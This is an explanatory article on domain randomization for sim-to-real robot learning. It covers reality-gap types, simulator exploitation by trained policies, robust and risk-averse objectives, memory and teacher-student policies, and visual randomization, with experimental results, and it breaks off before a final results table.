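# Domain randomization: training robots in varied simulators so that they work in the real world

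## Why robots are trained in simulators, and why the training fails to carry over

Domain randomization is a way of training robots in computer simulation. Engineers train a robot's control program in many copies of a simulator, each with slightly different physics, lighting or sensor errors chosen at random, and then install it on a real robot. They hope that a program able to cope with thousands of different simulated worlds will also cope with the real one. Roboticists have applied the method to walking robots, robot hands, drones and a soft robotic fish. They need it because the usual learning algorithms require far more practice than a physical robot can easily provide, and no simulator copies the physical world exactly.

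### Learning by trial and error

Most of this training uses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a small robot that illustrates the main terms. It has four legs, a ball-shaped body 15 cm across, eight motors and a matching simulator. The *state* is the full condition of the robot and its surroundings at a given moment, including the position and speed of every part, the floor and the cable trailing behind. The *observation* is the part of the state available to the robot, here 24 numbers giving joint angles and speeds, motion-sensor readings and the robot's heading relative to the goal. An *action* is the command sent to the motors at each step, here eight target joint positions. The *reward* is a number scoring each step, here the distance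 the body has moved in the wanted direction since the previous step, which is negative if the robot walks the wrong way. The *policy* is the program, usually a neural network, that turns observations into actions. An *episode* is one attempt, from a starting pose to a fall, a success or a time limit, after which everything returns to the start.

Learning consists of adjusting the policy so that it collects more reward over a whole episode. For a policy π the quantity to maximize is the expected return,

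$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $T$ is the number of steps, and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. The $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over chance, including the policy's own random choices, because the algorithm tries actions partly at random and then makes the ones that led to high reward more likely. Nobody has to tell it how legs work. The drawback is that it has only the consequences of its actions to go on, and it will learn from false consequences as readily as from true ones.

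### Why the trials happen in a simulator

Learning by trial and error takes many attempts. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019), an influential early success with a four-legged robot called ANYmal, estimated that a complicated policy needs hundreds of millions of samples. At fifty decisions a second, collecting just 100 million would take 23 days of continuous walking. Engineers also rarely train only once. Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 policies in simulation under various settings, each for the equivalent of about 13 hours, which would have taken one physical robot nearly three and a half years.

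Simulators shorten the wait because a graphics processor can run thousands of simulated robots at once. They also make failures easy to recover from. When a simulated robot falls, the software resets it to its starting position and begins the next episode. When the physical Ant got tangled in its own cable, somebody had to pause the run, free its legs and put it back in its circle. One leg broke during an experiment, and the feet wore through until the team gave them rubbery socks.

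Training directly on a real robot is still possible. Lupu and colleagues ran two algorithms on the Ant itself, and both produced competent walking in about an hour, though the simpler one reached only 2 to 4 cm per second. But the floor was flat, and the robot had oversized motors and was designed to survive random flailing. Lupu and colleagues expect more complex robots to need much more effort.

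### The reality gap

Roboticists use *reality gap* to mean both the difference between a simulator and the real system and the loss of performance it causes. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), separates the two and defines the loss as $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$, the absolute difference between a policy's return in the simulator and its return on the robot. The distinction is useful because a large error in the physics may cause no loss if the policy never gets near the situations the error affects. Using a simulator-trained policy on a real robot is *sim-to-real transfer*, and it is *zero-shot* when the policy gets no further training on the robot.

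Some of the gap comes from the physics of bodies and surfaces. Lupu and colleagues measured the friction between the Ant's feet and its fibreboard floor by tilting a plate of the same material, and used the result, 0.6, in the simulator. But as the real robot walked, it wore fine dust off the board, and the friction changed as the dust built up.

Actuators, the motors and their electronics, also cause problems. A simulated motor typically delivers exactly the torque (turning force) that the policy commands. *Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoids with Current Feedback* (2023) reports that a real humanoid's feet collided when it ran a policy trained with such ideal motors. Its feet also collided under a second policy, which had trained with realistically poor motors and looked robust in simulation but had no measurement of the actual torque. Only a third policy, which trained with poor motors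 and received a torque reading from the motor current, walked stably.

Real and simulated sensors differ more in the pattern of their errors than in the amount. A depth camera, which measures the distance to each point in view, is less precise at longer range and loses data at the edges of objects, but many simulators add the same amount of random noise everywhere. The remaining source of mismatch is appearance, which affects any robot that steers by camera. Simple simulated cameras leave out lens flare and the distortion caused by fast movement, and a robot trained in plain, tidy rooms may lose its way in a furnished one.

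*Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (2024) also mentions motors that respond differently as they heat up, irregular delays between parts of the hardware, and soft feet that most simulators treat as rigid.

### Wrong numbers and missing physics

For domain randomization the important question about any such error is whether the simulator has a setting that would remove it. Write the simulator as a function that gives the next state from the present state and action,

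$$s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t;\xi),$$

where ξ stands for the *simulator parameters*, the quantities the simulator lets its user set, such as friction, mass, delay or lighting. The real robot follows some other function, $f_{\text{real}}$. A *parametric mismatch* is an error that some setting of ξ would remove: there is a $\xi^*$ for which $f$ agrees with $f_{\text{real}}$, and the simulator happens to have a different value. A *structural mismatch* is an error that survives every setting of ξ, because the simulator lacks the effect altogether. Shi, in *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a 2026 guest lecture at Stanford, draws the same line under the name "non-parametric" and gives complex airflow and the behaviour of tyres as examples of effects that simulators miss.

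A wrong mass is a simple parametric error. If the Ant, which weighs 1.2 kg, were simulated at 1.0 kg, changing one number would fix the error. *System identification* means measuring the real robot to set the simulator's parameters. Engineers move the robot in known ways, record its motion, and choose the ξ for which the simulated motion is closest to the recording. This can correct wrong numbers, but Aljalbout and colleagues warn that it may be ineffective when the model's basic assumptions are false, as when a rigid-body simulator has to represent a body that deforms.

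Bending is the standard example of a structural mismatch. A robot's links, the segments between its joints, bend a little under load, and a simulator that treats them as rigid has no parameter for bending. Liu's *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, a set of notes on Shi's lecture, lists unmodelled link flex among the omitted effects. If an engineer imitates a bending shin by softening the simulated knee, is the mismatch still structural?

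A rigid shin on a springy knee can reproduce some of the effects of a shin that bends, but not all of them. Suppose a shin of length $L$ and bending stiffness $EI$ is fixed at the knee and a force $F$ pushes sideways on the foot. The foot moves by $FL^3/3EI$. With a rigid shin on a knee of stiffness $k$, it moves by $FL^2/k$, so setting $k=3EI/L$ gives the same movement for every small force. If only the foot's movement mattered, the error would be parametric. But the end of the rigid shin tilts a third less than the end of the bending one, and if something knocks the shin halfway along, the rigid shin moves twice as far at that point. The angle sensor in the real knee also registers none of the bend, which occurs below it, while the simulated sensor registers all of it, so a policy could learn to rely on a reading that the real robot never provides.

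No value of $k$ corrects all of this, so the mismatch is structural by the strict definition. But it may hardly matter for a robot whose loads come through its feet and whose policy tolerates errors of a degree or two. In practice, the boundary between the two kinds of mismatch depends on which motions the robot makes and how much error its policy tolerates.

Engineers can also move the boundary between parameter errors and structural errors by rewriting the simulator. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, simulated a robotic fish's flexible tail as rigid sections joined by five sprung hinges, which let them represent its flex as stiffness values they could measure and set. The water was harder to model. Their fluid model computes force only from the fish's present velocity and does not track the wake, although a real fin gets much of its thrust from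 the vortices it sheds. Fitting the model to recordings therefore inflated the fin's coefficients to make up for the missing wake, and one of them, for angular drag, came out more than twenty times the head's. At an early stage, some combinations of mass distribution and fluid coefficients made the simulated fish swim backwards under a forward stroke. Tuning parameters can hide a structural error for a while, but the error may then affect other parts of the simulation.

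### How a policy comes to exploit the simulator's errors

Training makes a simulator's errors more harmful because it favors policies that benefit from them. The algorithm reinforces any behavior that raises the return, whether the behavior is skillful or only works because of an error in the simulator. This is usually called "exploitation", but it involves no intent, and the policy needs no notion that it is in a simulator.

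In early experiments by Lupu and colleagues, some policies earned high rewards by rapidly flipping the motor commands between extremes, which made the Ant's feet jitter. The jitter carried the robot forward in the simulator but not on the physical robot. Once the team had traced the problem to the simulated contact between foot and floor, they could fix it by adjusting the contact's softness and damping until rapid motor commands no longer made the simulated Ant slide.

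Exploitation also has a statistical form, which Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) call the *simulation optimization bias* in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose two gaits would both carry a robot at 20 cm per second in reality, and the simulator misjudges each by 3 cm per second, independently and with equal chance of being too high or too low. The gait that looks faster will appear to do 23 cm per second three times out of four and 17 otherwise, for an average of 21.5. This prediction is too high on average, even though the simulator's errors average out to zero, because choosing the best candidate favours overestimates. Muratore and colleagues show that the bias is never negative when the search picks the best policy for a finite sample of simulated worlds.

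The Ant's results are consistent with this, though ten policies is a small sample. Lupu and colleagues chose ten policies of varying quality, all trained in simulation without domain randomization, and ran each on the physical robot. All ten walked in the right direction, but the policy that performed best in simulation ranked sixth on the robot.

A structural error in a simulator can give a whole range of behaviors rewards they would not earn in reality. In the fluid model of Maloney and colleagues, thrust grows with the square of the tail's speed, so a small, fast flutter can produce as much thrust as a large, slow stroke. A policy that controlled the motor directly learned to flutter the tail. It is expected to fail on the real robotic fish, but Maloney and colleagues never tested it. They capped the frequency of the tail beat, and the resulting policy, trained only in simulation, brought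 the fish within 5 cm of the target in 11 of 22 undisturbed trials in an outdoor pool.

Sometimes a simulator does not reproduce failures such as falls, so a policy trained in it has no reason to avoid them. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines simulators of the ANYmal robot that are neural networks fitted to recordings of motion. The 10,000 recorded rows contained no falls. Some of these simulators predicted held-out recordings accurately, but when policies trained in them, at most 0.2 per cent of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall. The same policies fell in all 80 episodes in a separate physics simulator. The audit did not use a physical robot for this test.

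### From added noise to domain randomization

These problems appeared well before deep learning. In the 1990s, researchers in evolutionary robotics developed controllers by repeatedly keeping the best of a population and altering them at random. Their controllers also exploited errors in simulators. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes, describes how Karl Sims's virtual swimming creatures evolved to exploit a crude method of stepping the physics forward in time, which had worked well for typical motion. Evolving controllers on real robots was slow. Even simple collision avoidance on a small wheeled robot, the Khepera, took 65 hours to evolve.

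In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether adding random error to simulated sensors and motors would help controllers carry over to a real robot. They evolved controllers for the Khepera robot with no noise, with as much noise as they had measured on the real robot, and with double that amount. They then gave each controller a subjective mark out of ten for how closely its real behaviour matched its simulated behaviour. For avoiding obstacles, the marks averaged 6.2 with no noise, 8 with the measured noise and 6.8 with double noise; for seeking a light, they averaged 5.6, 7.8 and 5.4. Each average covers only five runs. One controller evolved without noise circled its arena in simulation by turning exactly ninety degrees every time, which no real robot can do. One evolved with double noise relied on the extra noise to push its sensor readings over a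 threshold, and on the real robot it jittered almost on the spot.

Jakobi (1997), in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis*, concluded that the noise had been consistent enough for controllers to rely on. Jakobi argued that every simulation leaves out some features of the world and models the rest inaccurately, which is close to the division between structural and parametric mismatch. The remedy was to randomly vary both the invented and the inaccurate parts of the simulation from one trial to the next, so that a controller could score well every time only by ignoring the invented parts and tolerating error in the others. A simulator of about 300 lines of code, with random values in place of a maze's junction, produced controllers that steered a real Khepera robot through the maze. Jakobi then hypothesized that, with enough variation of this sort, it does not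 matter how inaccurate or incomplete the simulation is. This is a strong claim, and it requires the builder to first identify every invented feature that a controller might come to depend on, which Jakobi called the most difficult part.

Around 2015, researchers working with humanoid robots planned single movements that had to succeed across a small set of models with different physical parameters. The name "domain randomization" followed in 2017, in the title of a paper by Josh Tobin and colleagues about neural networks that process camera images. Engineers soon randomized friction, mass, delay and much else, training one policy for the best average return over all the random draws. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) trace the idea back through Jakobi and consider the main novelty of recent methods to be that they change the simulator's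 parameters directly, whereas the early work mostly added noise. For example, the ANYmal project of 2019 trained its policy on 30 versions of the robot, each with randomly drawn inertial properties.

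## What the method asks a policy to learn

Training the ANYmal policy on thirty slightly different robots was a small instance of a general recipe. The engineer chooses a *randomization distribution*, written $p(\xi)$, which sets the range of each simulator parameter and the probability of each value in it. The objective is the average return over all the simulated worlds this distribution can produce:

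$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\;\middle|\;\pi,\xi\right]\right].$$

The inner average is the expected return in a single simulator with parameters ξ. Domain randomization adds only the outer average, which runs over simulators, to the ordinary objective. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) used the resulting objective to train a robot arm in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*. *Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) maximizes the same quantity to train a controller that damps powertrain vibration.

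Training repeats a short loop:

1. Draw a value for every parameter in ξ from $p(\xi)$ and set the simulator to those values.
2. Run the current policy in that simulator for one episode. The policy receives its usual observations and is never given ξ.
3. Record the observations, actions and rewards.
4. After a batch of episodes, each from its own draw, adjust the policy as in ordinary reinforcement learning.
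5. Start again with new draws.

The algorithm estimates the outer average from the worlds sampled in each batch. Peng's team used 128 episodes for each update. Training doesn't use the real robot, so anything the engineer knows or guesses about it has to enter through the simulator and $p(\xi)$.

### One block, many frictions

Suppose two robot fingers press on opposite sides of a 0.5 kg block, each with force $F$. The block weighs 4.9 N. Friction at each finger can carry at most $\mu F$, where μ is the friction coefficient, so the block slips if $2\mu F$ is below 4.9 N. To hold it the fingers need

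$$F\;\ge\;\frac{4.9}{2\mu}=\frac{2.45}{\mu}.$$

In this example, the reward subtracts 1,000 points for dropping the block and one point for every newton of grip force, since a hard grip heats the motors and may damage the block.

The policy first trains in a simulator where μ is always 0.5. The weakest grip that holds the block is 4.9 N, and training settles close to it because squeezing harder lowers the score. If the real coefficient is 0.35, the block needs a grip of 7.0 N. The learned grip produces only 3.4 N of friction, and the block falls. The policy has no safety margin because its training never rewarded one.

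Now the simulator draws a new μ for each episode, with every value from 0.3 to 0.7 equally likely. If the fingers cannot sense friction, the policy has to use one force for all blocks. A grip of 4.9 N would drop half of them. With a penalty of 1,000 points per drop, the best average score comes from gripping at about 8.2 N, which is enough even at μ = 0.3. This grip also holds the real block, which has μ = 0.35. Nobody had to measure the real coefficient because it only had to lie inside the range.

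The real system must lie within, or very near, the family of simulators used in training, a requirement called *coverage*. If the real friction coefficient were 0.29, the 8.2 N grip would fail, because the policy has again learned the weakest grip that was sufficient in training, with no safety margin. *SPiDR* (2025) gives a more general example, in which the policy with the highest average reward always takes a high-reward action that breaks a safety limit in the real system. This happens even when every training simulator is arbitrarily close to the real system.

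Randomization can lower a policy's score during training even when it helps the policy handle varied physics. In a simulated test, *GzDRL* (2026) trained one policy with fixed physics and another with randomized physics to balance an upright pendulum on a flying drone. The randomized training scaled the mass, inertia and motor response times by up to 10 per cent either way, with new values every ten episodes. The policy trained this way scored lower during training, 398 against 428. Over 1,000 episodes with varied physics it scored higher, 643 against 440, although both policies' scores varied widely from episode to episode. The test was only in simulation, so it doesn't show whether the policy would transfer to a real drone.

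### What an average is willing to accept

The 8.2 N grip depends on the penalty for a drop as well as on the range of μ. If the penalty were 9 points instead of 1,000, the best average would come from gripping at 7.4 N and dropping about one block in thirteen.

Even with a 1,000-point penalty for each drop, the policy with the highest average score may still drop some blocks if those drops are rare enough. Suppose one block in a hundred is oily, with a friction coefficient of 0.1, and takes 24.5 N to hold. The policy cannot detect which blocks are oily, so it must grip every block with either enough force for the other 99 or the 24.5 N needed to hold them all.

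| Grip | Points lost, ordinary block | Points lost, oily block | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2 N | 8.2 | 1,008.2 | 18.2 |
| 24.5 N | 24.5 | 24.5 | 24.5 |

The lighter grip earns a higher average reward across the simulators, so the policy uses it and drops every oily block. The training algorithm worked correctly, since this is the policy the objective specifies.

The alternative from robust control theory is to maximize the return in the least favorable world,

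$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\xi}\;J(\pi,\xi),$$

where $J(\pi,\xi)$ is the return of policy π in simulator ξ. This objective ignores probabilities altogether. It chooses 24.5 N, and the robot squeezes every block three times as hard as it needs to for the sake of one in a hundred. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that worst-case training can produce policies too pessimistic to do well in typical conditions. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) puts the opposite case: an average is unacceptable where safety or regulation demands good performance in situations that carry little weight in it, and where nobody can check the policy enough beforehand.

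Training for average performance also leaves worst-case performance largely to chance. *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) trained several policies by domain randomization over the same set of simulated worlds, changing only the random seed, and their worst-case scores differed enormously. Two policies can fail in quite different worlds but have nearly the same average score, so the objective rates them about equally.

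*Conditional value at risk* is a compromise between the two objectives that averages over only the worst fraction ε of outcomes. With ε = 1 it is the ordinary average, and as ε shrinks it approaches the worst case. In the block example, oily blocks make up one in ten of the worst tenth of outcomes, compared with one in a hundred overall. Over that tenth, the light grip loses about 108 points on average and the firm grip still loses 24.5, so the firm grip is better.

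*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) turned this into a training procedure. In each round, it drew 240 simulators, ran one episode in each, and adjusted the policy using only the 10% of episodes with the lowest returns. The early rounds used all the episodes, because throwing away the good ones from the start made learning unstable. The main test was a simulated one-legged hopper with a torso mass between 3 and 9 units. Policies trained at a single mass fell over when the mass changed even slightly. The policy trained on the worst 10% hopped well across the whole range, with almost no loss in performance.

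The hopper lost very little by being cautious, while the gripper loses something on every block. How much a robust policy loses depends on whether a single behavior works well in all the worlds, as one evidently did for the hopper. In the lecture notes *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, Lee (2026) expects the loss to be greatest in tasks that need speed and precision, where a policy trained across widely different physics may act conservatively even on a robot that matches the simulator's standard settings.

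### How often to draw

The description so far has assumed that each simulated world lasts one episode. This is the usual practice, though Muratore and colleagues point out in their review that it has no rigorous theoretical justification. The reasons they give are practical. Redrawing every parameter at every step would make the returns much noisier, and would usually mean rebuilding the simulation each time. In their example, if the cubes in a stack change size while their positions stay fixed, they either lose contact or overlap, and correcting this at every step would create movement that no real stack has.

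Other quantities change from moment to moment, so it makes sense to draw them again at every step. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) draws the robot's starting condition once per episode and its sensor noise at every simulation step. Draws can also be less frequent. In *LocoWM* (2026), each simulated copy of a legged robot receives its body mass and foot friction when the program starts and keeps them throughout training. The average still covers the range because many copies run in parallel.

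A policy can in principle work out a randomized value that stays fixed for a whole episode, but it can only smooth or tolerate noise that changes at every step. *ADEPT* (Lee, Yin and colleagues, 2026) trained robot hands at NVIDIA with both kinds of error in the same joint sensors. Each simulated sensor gets a constant error of up to 0.08 radians, about 4.6 degrees, at the start of an episode, and a new random error with a standard deviation of 0.08 radians at every step. If a joint stays still, averaging a hundred readings cuts the random error to a tenth of its size. Averaging doesn't reduce the constant error, which the policy can discover only from other evidence, such as a finger touching an object earlier than expected from the sensor reading.

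It sometimes helps to redraw a quantity during an episode even if it is constant in reality. Singh, Morisawa and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a walking policy for HRP-5P, a life-sized humanoid. They varied joint damping, joint friction and the mass and balance of each body part, and found that redrawing these about every half second, less than the time of one leg swing, worked much better than redrawing them once per episode. Their explanation is that real joint friction is more complicated than the simulator's friction model, and that the policy cannot come to depend on any one version of the wrong model if the coefficient keeps changing. Their policy network had no memory, which suits this schedule because any friction estimate it remembered would be out of date half a second later.

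### Caution or inference

The gripper used 8.2 N on every block because it could not tell the blocks apart. If μ were known, it could apply exactly $2.45/\mu$, which averages 5.2 N over the range from 0.3 to 0.7. The extra 3 N is needed only because μ is unknown, and part of it can be saved. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish policies that act the same way whatever the simulator's parameters are from policies that use memory to detect the parameters and react to them.

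If the fingers have a sensor that detects slipping, a sensible strategy is to start at 8.2 N, ease off until the block begins to slip, tighten slightly, and hold that force. A policy without memory cannot do this, because once the slipping stopped, its observations would look as they did before and it would start easing off again. The policy has to remember the force at which the block began to slip.

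In some families of simulated worlds, no single way of responding to the present state works in every world. For example, if a cart's motor may have its wires crossed, the same command pushes the cart left in half the worlds and right in the other half. Any fixed response to the cart's position is wrong half the time, but a policy that pushes once and observes the result can succeed in both. *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2026) gives mathematical examples of collections of systems that no single memoryless linear controller can stabilize but a controller using past observations can. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) explains why memory helps. In one known world, a policy needs only the present state, but when the training procedure picks a world without revealing which one,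 past states and actions contain clues about it, and the best policy will in general use them.

There are two common ways to supply a memory. The simpler is to give the network its last few observations and actions as extra inputs. The other is a *recurrent network*, which keeps a list of numbers $z_t$ and updates it at every step:

$$z_t=g(z_{t-1},\,o_t,\,a_{t-1}),\qquad a_t=\pi(o_t,\,z_t),$$

where $o_t$ is the observation and $a_t$ the action. Training adjusts $g$ along with the rest of the policy, so the memory comes to hold whatever raises the return. The most common version, the LSTM (long short-term memory), has learned gates that control which numbers to keep and which to overwrite.

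The policy in effect performs system identification in every episode, without anyone deciding what it should identify. Engineers can also do this explicitly, by training a separate network to predict parameters such as friction and mass from recent history and feeding the predictions to the policy. Peng's team objected that this requires a list of the important parameters in advance, and that any such list relies on assumptions about the physics that may not hold in reality.

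Memory alone is not enough, though, because Lee's notes add that the history must contain informative measurements, which depends partly on the policy's actions. A gripper that squeezes every block at 8.2 N never detects a slip, so it could remember the whole episode without learning anything about μ. Loosening its grip could reveal more about the friction, but training will favor this only if the force saved later is worth the risk of dropping the block. *PrivilegedDreamer* (2025) argues that without this kind of inference, domain randomization tends to produce overly conservative policies when the simulated worlds differ widely.

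### The puck-pushing experiment

Peng and colleagues compared policies with and without memory on a real robot. A seven-jointed Fetch arm had to push a puck across a table to a randomly chosen target. The reward was −1 at every step until the puck came within 7 cm of the target, then 0. This reward gives almost no guidance at first, so the team also replayed failed attempts with the puck's final position as the target.

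They randomized 95 parameters. The mass of each arm segment varied from a quarter to four times its standard value, joint damping from a fifth to twenty times, and the puck's friction coefficient from 0.1 to 5. Table height varied by 4 cm. They sampled quantities such as mass and friction on a logarithmic scale, which makes halving a value as likely as doubling it. Sensor noise and the time between actions changed at every step. The time between actions was 0.04 seconds plus a random delay averaging between 1 and 8 milliseconds, and they drew that average once per episode.

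The learning algorithm used two networks, the policy and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward should follow a given action so that the algorithm can judge whether the action turned out better or worse than expected. Randomization makes this judgment harder. A 5 N grip holds a block with μ = 0.6 and drops one with μ = 0.4, so a critic without access to μ will attribute to the action a result that was due to the randomly chosen friction. But the critic is needed only during training in the simulator, where the true parameters are known. Peng's team therefore gave them to the critic but not to the policy, and called this an "omniscient critic". Such designs are now usually called *asymmetric actor-critic*.

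Training used about 100 million samples and took about eight hours on a 100-core cluster. The team did little calibration, and the joints of the simulated and real arms followed visibly different paths when given the same commands. The success rates were as follows, with the simulated ones measured under randomly drawn physics.

| Policy | Physics in training | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Real trials |
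|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent (LSTM) | randomized | 91% | 89% | 28 |
| Non-recurrent, with the last 8 states and actions as input | randomized | 87% | 70% | 20 |
| Non-recurrent, present state only | randomized | 83% | 67% | 12 |
| Non-recurrent, present state only | fixed | 51% | 0% | 10 |

Randomization clearly had an effect, since the same kind of network succeeded in none of ten trials without it and eight of twelve with it. The evidence that memory helped is weaker. The recurrent policy succeeded in 25 of 28 trials, and the policy given eight past steps succeeded in 14 of 20. If the two policies were equally good, a gap that large in favor of the recurrent one would occur about one time in ten. Success rates also don't show what the memory held, so it is plausible but unproven that it encoded friction or mass.

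The team then trained recurrent policies with one source of variation removed at a time. Success on the real arm fell to 64 per cent with the arm's masses fixed, 48 per cent with the puck's friction fixed, 29 per cent without the few milliseconds of random delay, and 25 per cent without sensor noise. In this experiment, randomizing delay and sensor noise mattered more for closing the reality gap than randomizing mass and friction.

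In a final test they attached a packet of chips to the underside of the puck, which lowered its friction and made its contact with the table irregular. The recurrent policy succeeded 91 per cent of the time, about as often as before. It had never encountered a packet of chips in simulation, but it had trained on friction coefficients spanning a factor of fifty, and the slippery, uneven puck may have responded to the arm much like some of the simulated ones.

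### Copying a teacher that has the answers

Learning to infer the properties of the world while also learning to act in it is hard, especially when the robot has to work from camera images. A widely used alternative, particularly common for walking robots, splits the job in two. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) describes the standard form. Engineers first use reinforcement learning to train a *teacher* policy that receives *privileged information*, meaning facts the simulator can supply but a real robot cannot measure, such as exact friction or contact forces. They then train a *student* policy, which will run on the real robot, to reproduce the teacher's actions using only what the robot's sensors provide.

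The split helps because copying is easier than reinforcement learning. The teacher supplies a target action at every step, whereas in reinforcement learning the student would get a score and have to work out which of its actions earned it.

For the peg-inserting hands in *ADEPT*, the teacher receives, among other things, the exact position of the hole and the forces between the peg and the board. The student works from two cameras and the robot's own joint readings, plus touch sensors in all five fingertips on one of the robots, and has an LSTM for memory. While learning to copy the teacher, the student controls the simulated robot, and the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each situation. If the teacher were in control, the student would see only the situations a competent policy gets into and would have no examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. Lee and colleagues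 also train the student to predict the position of the peg's corners, which the simulator provides exactly, because copying actions alone does not directly teach the student to see how the peg is turned.

Copying a teacher can produce a bad policy when the student lacks information the teacher has, even if each of the teacher's actions is right. In the block example, a teacher that knows μ grips at $2.45/\mu$, so its force ranges from 3.5 N to 8.2 N. A student with no slip sensor can't tell the blocks apart. If training penalizes the squared difference between its force and the teacher's, the best it can do is grip at the teacher's average, 5.2 N. That grip drops every block with μ below 0.47, which is 43 per cent of them. A policy with the same sensors, trained directly on the reward, would have gripped at 8.2 N and dropped none.

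*RAIL* (2026) calls this shortfall an irreducible imitation gap and addresses it by letting the teacher act only on information that the student's observations also contain. Other methods leave the teacher unrestricted and train the student partly on the task reward, so that it can depart from the teacher where copying fails. Neither approach gives the student the information it lacks. Lee's notes advise that when the teacher relies on something no history of observations reveals, the student must either learn a robust response or get more sensors. For the gripper, that means returning to 8.2 N or adding a slip sensor.

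## Randomizing what the robot sees and senses

Adding a slip sensor to the gripper would help only if the simulated sensor gave readings like the real one's. The same is true of every sensor a robot has. Cameras are especially hard to imitate because the simulator has to supply the color, texture and lighting of everything in view. Engineers can randomize these as well, usually so that the robot learns to ignore differences that don't matter to its task. A robot looking for a cup should do the same thing whatever the color of the tablecloth, whereas a gripper should respond to friction.

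### Teaching a network to ignore appearance

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to predict the coordinates of an object on a table from a single webcam image. They used supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer. The exact coordinates were available because the simulator had placed the object.

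The simulator generated varied pictures that were not meant to look realistic. For each one, it covered every surface with a random color, a gradient between two random colors, or a checkerboard of two. It changed the number and position of the lights and put up to ten other objects on the table. It also moved the camera within a 10 by 5 by 10 cm box and turned it by up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees).

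Random colors help because a network lowers its training error by using any feature that correlates with the right answer. If the target is always red in training, the network can learn to look for the red patch, and it may fail when a real lamp makes the object look brown. If the target is green in one picture and a purple checkerboard in the next, color doesn't help the network locate it. Only shape and size stay the same, so training pushes the network to rely on those and to treat the colors of real wood and plastic as one more variation.

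Tobin's team tested the method on 480 photographs of eight simple shapes. The average error was about 1.5 cm, three to five times the error on simulated images. The table's height was fixed, so the network only had to find a position on a flat surface. A robot arm that used two of the detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts on cluttered tables.

The team also removed parts of the randomization one at a time. Without other objects in the training images, the error on cluttered tables rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Fixing the camera in place raised the error for an object on its own from 1.3 to 2.0 cm, and leaving out pixel noise made almost no difference. Accuracy dropped sharply with fewer than 1,000 textures. With 1,000 textures, training on 1,000 images worked about as well as training on 10,000, so new textures helped more than new object positions.

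A few months earlier, Sadeghi and Levine (2016), in *CAD2RL*, flew a small drone through real corridors using a network trained only on simulated pictures. They built twelve simulated corridors, trained the network in nine of them, and randomized the wall textures, lights and furniture. The network used one camera image to score 1,681 flight directions by how well each would keep the drone clear of obstacles. In one university building, the drone flew 164 meters with six collisions. With a simpler network, which predicted only whether the next meter was clear, it collided thirteen times over nearly the same distance. Both networks were trained on randomized pictures, so comparing them shows the benefit of reinforcement learning, not of randomization.

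Sadeghi and Levine tested randomization separately by having networks mark the open space in 620 real images. The network trained on randomized corridors beat those trained on the same corridors with fixed textures, as well as one trained on a realistic 3D reconstruction of a corridor in one of the test buildings. Because the reconstruction covered only one place with one set of textures, the result supports variety more strongly than it counts against realism.

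The clearest measurement comes from *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), in which OpenAI's robot hand turned the faces of a Rubik's cube. A network estimated the cube's position, orientation and face angles using images from three cameras. The team trained this network with and without randomized images. Each figure below is from the best of three training runs.

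| Error | Randomized: simulated images | Randomized: real images | Not randomized: simulated images | Not randomized: real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 6.52° | 7.81° | 3.95° | 128.83° |
| Position | 2.63 mm | 6.47 mm | 2.97 mm | 69.40 mm |
| Angle of top face | 11.95° | 15.92° | 8.56° | 85.33° |

The network trained without randomization judged the orientation of simulated cubes better than the one trained with it, but on real images it did roughly as well as guessing. Two orientations picked at random differ by about 126° on average, and two random face angles by 90°. Comparing the networks only on simulated images would have led to choosing the wrong one.

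Akkaya and colleagues also used automatic domain randomization (ADR), which widens a parameter's range whenever the network does well at the range's edge. As the ranges grew, the orientation error on real images fell from 8.93° to 8.44° and then 7.48°, while the error on simulated images, which were becoming harder, rose from 5.02° to about 15.7°. The three networks trained for 21, 31 and 75 hours, so longer training may explain part of the gain.

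### Which visual factors matter

Many robots now run on *vision-language-action models*, large networks that take a camera image and a written instruction and put out motor commands. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, studied which kinds of randomization help such a model, using more than 10,000 trials on a real two-armed robot. For each of five tasks, such as pressing a bell or stacking two bowls, they trained the model to copy 100 simulated demonstrations. They repeated this with different factors randomized and no real training data. Averaged over the five tasks, the success rates on the real robot were:

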